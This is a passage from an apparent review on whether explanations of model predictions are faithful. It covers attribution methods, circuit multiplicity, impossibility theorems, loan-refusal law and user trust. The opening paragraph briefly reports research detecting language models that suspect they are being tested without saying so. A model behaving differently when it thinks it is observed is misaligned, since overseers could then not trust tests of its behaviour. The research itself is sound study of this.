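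The objection is more serious when no such check exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and usually became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registered artificial wording would show the same pattern. They propose reporting claims about what a state does separately from claims that identify it, and labelling the former as hypotheses until an intervention has confirmed them. Editing the rhyme is one such intervention.

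*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that users of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) still judge them mainly by how well they reconstruct activations. Some newer work changes the training or adds other tests. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) rewarded descriptions for indicating the whole range of activations they could fit, and found that this slowed the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled a model. Performance on all their tests improved early in training but later declined on some.

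## Whether there is one correct account of what drove a prediction

Researchers who check an NLA's description of a model against an attribution graph assume there is one fact for both to describe. Model W gives some reason to doubt this. Although we know its rule completely, reasonable ways of measuring how much "dull" contributed to its prediction give different answers.

### Four correct answers about one word

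If we delete only "dull", W's probability for "negative" stays at 0.95 because "wooden" is still there, so "dull" scores 0. If we start with neither adjective and add "dull", the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so "dull" scores 0.45. Its Shapley value is 0.225, the average of the 0.45 it contributes when added before "wooden" and the 0 it contributes when added after.

We could also look for a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of words that is enough for the prediction but isn't enough if we remove any of them. W has two, "dull" alone and "wooden" alone, so the choice between them is arbitrary if a method reports only one.

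| Question about W | Answer for "dull" |
|---|---|
| How much would the probability fall if we deleted only this word? | 0 |
| How much would the word add to a review with neither adjective? | 0.45 |
| What is its share if we average over the order of adding the words? | 0.225 |
| Is it enough for the prediction by itself? | yes, and so is "wooden" |

All four answers are correct. An editor who wants to know whether cutting "dull" would change the classification needs the first answer, but that answer would mislead an editor who plans to cut both adjectives.

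Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, call the first score a full effect, the second a pure effect and the Shapley value a partial effect. They prove that if methods treat missing features in the same way, the differences between these scores come entirely from interactions between features. For W, the interaction between the adjectives is

f(both) − f("dull" only) − f("wooden" only) + f(neither) = 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.5 = −0.45

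The pure effect ignores the interaction and gives 0.45, the Shapley value includes half of it and gives 0.225, and the full effect includes all of it and gives 0. In model R, the rating doesn't interact with any other word, so it scores 0.45 under all three rules.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. When they compared each method's 11 highest-ranked words for a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. This measure is strict, since two nearly identical lists would score close to zero if one were shifted by a single place. On images, LIME's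 and KernelSHAP's rankings of regions had a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In 86% of responses to a separate survey about pairs of conflicting explanations, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey argue that many disagreements between explanation methods aren't real conflicts, because the methods calculate different quantities. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while KernelSHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a baseline among the input features. It would be more worrying if one method gave different rankings on different runs with the same settings.

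Herbinger and colleagues reduced disagreement between explanation methods by dividing the inputs into regions. They trained models to predict hourly bicycle rentals, which peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single average effect for the time of day hides this difference. After up to three levels of yes-or-no splits, the disagreement between pairs of methods fell to 2–16% of its original size.

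Dividing up the inputs can make the three rules agree, but it doesn't show which one was right. Suppose we separate the reviews that contain "wooden" from those that don't. All three rules now give "dull" a score of 0 in the first group and 0.45 in the second. Our review is in the first group, where "wooden" also scores 0 because every review contains it. The rules agree only because the grouping holds "wooden" fixed.

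Explanations can also disagree because they describe different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found on 24 datasets that models with the same predictions could have very different attributions, especially if one was linear and the other built from decision trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees, so an accurate ranking has to change from one model to the next. If fidelity concerns one particular model, it doesn't require rankings to stay the same across models.

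### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more troubling result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, because it applies to scores calculated correctly for a single model. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

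The theorem's first main condition is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. The second is that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks are usually flexible enough.

Suppose we want to use the scores to tell whether the model behaves in one way or another near the input, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. The theorem states that

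specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent, each taken for the model where it is lowest. A test based only on the scores can't be guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

A positive score for a feature doesn't always mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, as two models with a single feature x show. The baseline is 0, and we want to explain the output at x = 1. The first model's output is x. The second model's output is 3x up to x = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, and 2 − x after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the first output and reduces the second. If the second model were scoring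 a loan application, an applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase x would be misled.

The theorem doesn't cover W, because a word can only be present or absent, but the same problem occurs. A model that starts at 0.5 and adds 0.225 for each of the two adjectives gives our review 0.95, and each adjective has a Shapley value of 0.225, as for W. Yet deleting "dull" would lower this model's output to 0.725 and leave W's unchanged.

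A worst-case theorem might not matter much for networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They measured how well each method's attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

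The theorem still leaves several options. Complete and linear methods identify the behaviour of linear models correctly, and a gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. We can also just run the model. To find out whether it responds to a feature, we can try n random values of the feature within a distance δ and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

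1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect the effect at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90%.

### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal workings can remove some of the ambiguity, as it would for models W and S, which differ only in their programs. Trained networks don't come with a readable program, so researchers have to infer one.

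In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the evidence inside a network leads to a single explanation. They trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

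One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections. They kept the circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they swapped internal states between inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

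| What they counted in this network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that computed XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Perfect matches between the two algorithms and groups of neurons | 159 |

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

The 85 circuits are less surprising than they look, because a circuit passes if it would be enough without the rest of the network. "Dull" and "wooden" each pass a similar test for W. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed tests on the whole network and include both algorithms. But the network has only two binary inputs, apart from some added noise, so researchers have few ways to tell algorithms apart. The number of explanations also fell when networks had to learn several logic gates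 at once, though only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but argue that somebody would have to show why the problem should disappear.

Later work found multiple circuits in language models too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for circuits that could do the task on their own, with a penalty for reusing connections they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both produced the right name every time but shared only 96 connections.

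In another test, removing any one of three particular connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. W's two adjectives showed the same pattern.

How much circuits differ depends partly on what they have to reproduce, and stricter requirements seem to leave less room for difference. With one search method, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

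Circuits with different connections may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using groups of words that differed in how common they were in the models' training data. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that search methods pick from many interchangeable circuits.

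*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found less agreement on the task with the two names. Mahale ran circuit searches on GPT-2 with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work, then turned each circuit into a statement that a company could file with a regulator. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73% of the time, or 27% when he compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement. The circuits also differed in which examples they got right. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right only about half the time. Circuits that can't do the task don't explain well how a model does it, so their disagreement is weak evidence about good explanations. Larger circuits were up to 95% accurate, but they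 still differed almost as much in which examples they got right.

How much circuits vary also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured redundancy one prediction at a time. He gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the values they had on the first step alone. This usually made the first step's answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the final answer, "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the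 12 neurons.

Replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it (3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third). This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative. But the experiment shows that redundancy varies between predictions and that researchers can measure it.

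### Three responses

One response is to make fidelity relative to a stated question and a stated set of interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that the best explanation becomes an objective matter once researchers specify three things: the questions it must answer, the form it may take and how to measure its errors. The error of an explanation e is then

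L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. The best argument for this response is that it accounts for the different scores for "dull" without making the truth a matter of opinion. People choose the question, but the model determines the answer.

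The choice of questions still needs care. The table compares three explanations of W by the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. The four versions of the review are the original, one without "dull", one without "3/10" and one without either adjective.

| Explanation of W | Error on all four versions | Error if we only delete "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| either adjective is enough | 0 | 0 |
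| only "dull" matters | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| only "3/10" matters | 0.225 | 0 |

The explanation that cites the rating is perfect if the only test is deleting "dull". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that researchers could choose questions that favor their preferred explanation, and asks them to state their choice so that readers can judge it.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring fidelity in degrees. Any explanation much simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, so a strict standard would reject nearly all of them, and we would learn little from each new counterexample. They suggested measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of inputs. The experiments with planted words support this, since no explainer was best for every rule and network. A doctor could reasonably use a method that is reliable for the kind of patient being treated,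 even if it fails elsewhere. However, a degree of fidelity still depends on the set of questions asked. The error of 0.1125 for "only 'dull' matters" would change if we chose different edits.

A more radical response is to ask which explanation is useful instead of which is true. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient. If two accounts of a network predict the same result for every intervention anyone will make, choosing between them has no practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend starting from the user's task and looking for a method that solves it directly.

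But an explanation can seem useful without describing anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT network with random weights. A probe could use the network's internal states to classify the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Tests of usefulness therefore need controls such as random networks. An explanation that was good enough for one use may also fail when people find a new use for it.

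### Why "3/10" is still wrong about W

The rules that assign different credit to "dull" all assign none to the rating. Deleting "3/10" from the review leaves W's output at 0.95, and adding it to a review with neither adjective leaves the output at 0.5. The rating's Shapley value is 0, and no minimal sufficient set contains it. The choice of rule affects only how credit is divided between "dull" and "wooden".

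"3/10" may well be the right answer to a different question, such as which part of the review best predicts its label, and observational Shapley values might assign it some credit. But that question is about the data, not about what W used.

To show that the rating never affects W's output, we have to test it with all four combinations of the two adjectives. "3/10" doesn't change the output in any of them. Deleting the rating from the full review alone wouldn't be enough, since deleting "dull" has no effect there either.

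## Which uses of explanations require fidelity

An explanation that wrongly cites "3/10" as model W's evidence does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the review is negative. But a website that is about to remove ratings from its reviews might, because of it, replace a model that would have kept working. The harm depends on what people do with the explanation and whether they can find out in time that it is false.

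| User | What they want to know | How they could discover that an explanation is false |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused a loan | what counted against them, and whether they can contest it | seldom possible without the lender's model |
| Auditor | whether the model used a forbidden feature | test the model, if the company allows it |
| Developer | whether the model relies on a shortcut | edit the input and run the model again |
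| Clinician | whether to accept the model's advice | see how the patient fares, perhaps too late |
| Scientist | which hypothesis to test next | run the experiment |

People who are refused a loan have the greatest need for a faithful explanation, because they have to act on it but cannot check it. The law on loan refusals reflects this need.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered or scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that a lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. An annotator would probably not mark a car's age as a reason, so the rule puts fidelity above plausibility.

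The standard is narrow, however. Under the official interpretation, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The first wording doesn't tell applicants that their residence was too short. Yet the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lists "their short residence in the area" among the reasons worth knowing.

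The interpretation also accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a credit score. One is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another is to compare the applicant with the average for those who only just passed. In this invented example, more points are better.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
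|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Debts | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 27 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects income and length of residence, while the second selects length of residence and debts. When the score is a sum of points, the gaps in the first method are the interventional Shapley values with their signs reversed. Reasonable methods rank the factors differently, as with the credit for "dull", but none of them allows the lender to cite a factor it never scored.

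Recent changes have left this standard alone. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars withdrawn in May 2025, one on giving reasons when a decision comes from a complex algorithm and one on using sample forms, but it does not include the official interpretation. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 ended liability under Regulation B for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special lending programs. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit against those changes, but the dispute doesn't concern the reasons lenders give. A second rule, in May 2026, dropped the reasons for refusals from the data lenders report on small-business loans, which are separate from the notices they send to applicants.

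Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This would help applicants whose records are wrong, but a complete list of inputs doesn't show which ones mattered, so it can't replace a statement of the principal reasons.

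### A ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer, CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, it gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The score suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment had led to a refusal, so the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was false.

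The Court of Justice ruled that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and comprehensible, whereas the American interpretation doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted.

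The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such explanations need care when reasons are redundant. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 or owes more than €10,000, and an applicant fails on both counts. Raising only the income or reducing only the debt wouldn't change the result, just as deleting only "dull" has no effect on W. A lender that tested one change at a time might report that neither fact mattered. From a useful explanation, the applicant would learn that both have to change.

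The Austrian court also asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation, because otherwise a company could invent one. Its expert had proposed giving her a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year, including other people's. The Court of Justice didn't adopt a general requirement of this kind. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Applicants may therefore have to rely on an official to check whether they received the faithful explanation they have a right to.

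*The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, still treated the judgment as the main reference point in November 2026. The post describes a newer right under the EU's consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation if their credit assessment involved any automated processing of their data, while the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

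### Useful explanations that are false

A clinician deciding whether to accept a model's advice mostly needs to know whether the advice is right. An explanation can help with that without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, so they reject the wrong answers and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

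Suppose the model classifies 80 out of 100 film reviews correctly. Somebody who accepts every answer gets 80 right. With this explainer, they could reject the 20 wrong answers and, since there are only two labels, get all 100 right. An explainer can be as useful as possible for this task and have no fidelity.

The example is extreme because the explainer has to detect when the model is wrong. An explainer that can do that could show a red or green light instead, which would help just as much without misleading anybody about the model. But a developer who believed the highlights would waste time investigating why the model was so sensitive to commas.

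*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proposes judging explanations partly by how closely their plausibility tracks whether the model is right. The example also shows a risk in this proposal, because the punctuation explainer would score extremely well. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, but someone would have to test that assumption separately.

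Their data from doctors suggest that plausibility affects whether people follow advice. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans. They gave an initial judgment, saw the model's answer with a heat map, and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't.

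Jin and colleagues concluded that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a model's advice, and a further analysis adjusting for each scan's difficulty supported this. They acknowledged that a doctor who agreed with the model may have reached the same grade independently. The influence could also run the other way, because a doctor who has already decided that the model is wrong may rate its heat map poorly.

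Written explanations can have the same effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured this by asking people which of a language model's answers they believed. False trust is the share of those believed answers that are wrong. Each condition had 25 participants, who had a stake in judging correctly. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and the demerits of an answer.

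Arguments for and against an answer don't have to describe how the model chose it. A good summary of them may be more useful than a faithful account of the model to people who only want to decide whether to believe the answer. A clinician still needs fidelity to learn why a model fails, for example because it relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs.

### Whether readers can detect an unfaithful explanation

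Auditors can't rely on their own judgment of whether an explanation is faithful. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 47 law students trusted a bail model more after seeing explanations that concealed its unfairness. An auditor who read only the company's explanations could be misled in the same way, so an audit for discrimination requires access to the model or its decisions.

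In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) showed eight people 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. Each decision appeared in four forms: BERT's label alone, an explanation by GPT, one that GPT wrote after seeing BERT's label, and one that also drew on SHAP scores for each word. The participants rated each form for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, which produced 9,600 ratings. The correlation between their faithfulness ratings and the thesis's measure of true faithfulness was below 0.03.

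The thesis defined true faithfulness by agreement with words that human annotators had marked, which doesn't measure fidelity, so this result doesn't show that readers can't detect unfaithful explanations. A more informative finding is that the participants' trust hardly depended on whether the classification was right. Their trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96–98% as high as for right ones, and all the GPT explanations got higher ratings than the label alone. The study had only eight participants, so other readers may behave differently.

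There is some evidence that fidelity helps people predict a model's decisions. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations that divide a photograph of a bird into parts and give each part a share of the credit for the model's decision. These shares had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing the parts, compared with at most 0.34 for rival methods. In a pilot study with 33 people, those who saw these explanations predicted the model's decisions most often. But two of the three rivals were classifiers with their own built-in explanations, so the new model may have been easier to predict. The paper reports that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, so small pilots like this one make up much of the evidence.

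### Accurate explanations that people misread

A faithful explanation can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that highlighted words can be faithful by the usual definition and still be no help in disputing a decision, debugging a model or deciding whether to take its advice.

In one example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The classifier has one component that selects words from the review and a second that predicts the sentiment from those words. The first has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but the developers also trained it to imitate human annotators, who tend to avoid giving a country as a reason, so it selects only "disappointed". The second component then predicts "negative", though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have reversed the decision.

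The highlight accurately shows what the second component received, but readers will wrongly take it as the reason for the whole system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use "social attribution" to mean the intentions that people read into a system's behaviour. For instance, if a program always translates "doctor" as male, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Developers can't control such interpretations, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers should first find out what people will take an explanation to mean and then design the system to make that true.

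They propose a system that first predicts from the whole text and then looks for words that lead to the same prediction on their own. Highlighting these words means only that they support the decision. For model R, "3/10" would lead to the same prediction on its own, but "dull" would not.

The check doesn't fully solve the problem in the Iran example. "Disappointed" might be enough by itself for a negative prediction, so the highlight could still leave out "Iran". That may be acceptable to somebody who wants evidence for the answer, but not under Regulation B if the omitted factor were a principal reason for refusing a loan.

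Comprehensibility is therefore a separate requirement, and companies can test for it. A lender could show its notices to people, ask what changes they think would lead to approval, and run the model with those changes. If "length of residence" led some of them to think they had lived at one address for too long, the notice would need rewriting even though it named the right factor.

### Explanations as leads

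Developers and scientists can use less reliable explanations if they treat them as suggestions. If a heat map highlights a hospital's mark on an X-ray, a developer can cover the mark and run the model again, which wastes only a little time if the lead is false. A scientist can likewise test a suggested gene in new samples. The gene is worth testing because of its relation to the disease, but an explanation's fidelity to the model doesn't guarantee that relation.

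Omissions do more harm, because developers seldom test for a shortcut they don't suspect. Jin and colleagues describe a study by Adebayo and others in which explanations were only sometimes reliable at revealing known shortcuts in five image-classification tasks. In another study, on detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, only two of six explainers were good at revealing shortcuts. Jin and colleagues also cite a survey of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which 32% chose an explainer for its plausibility, which is a particularly bad criterion for finding shortcuts.
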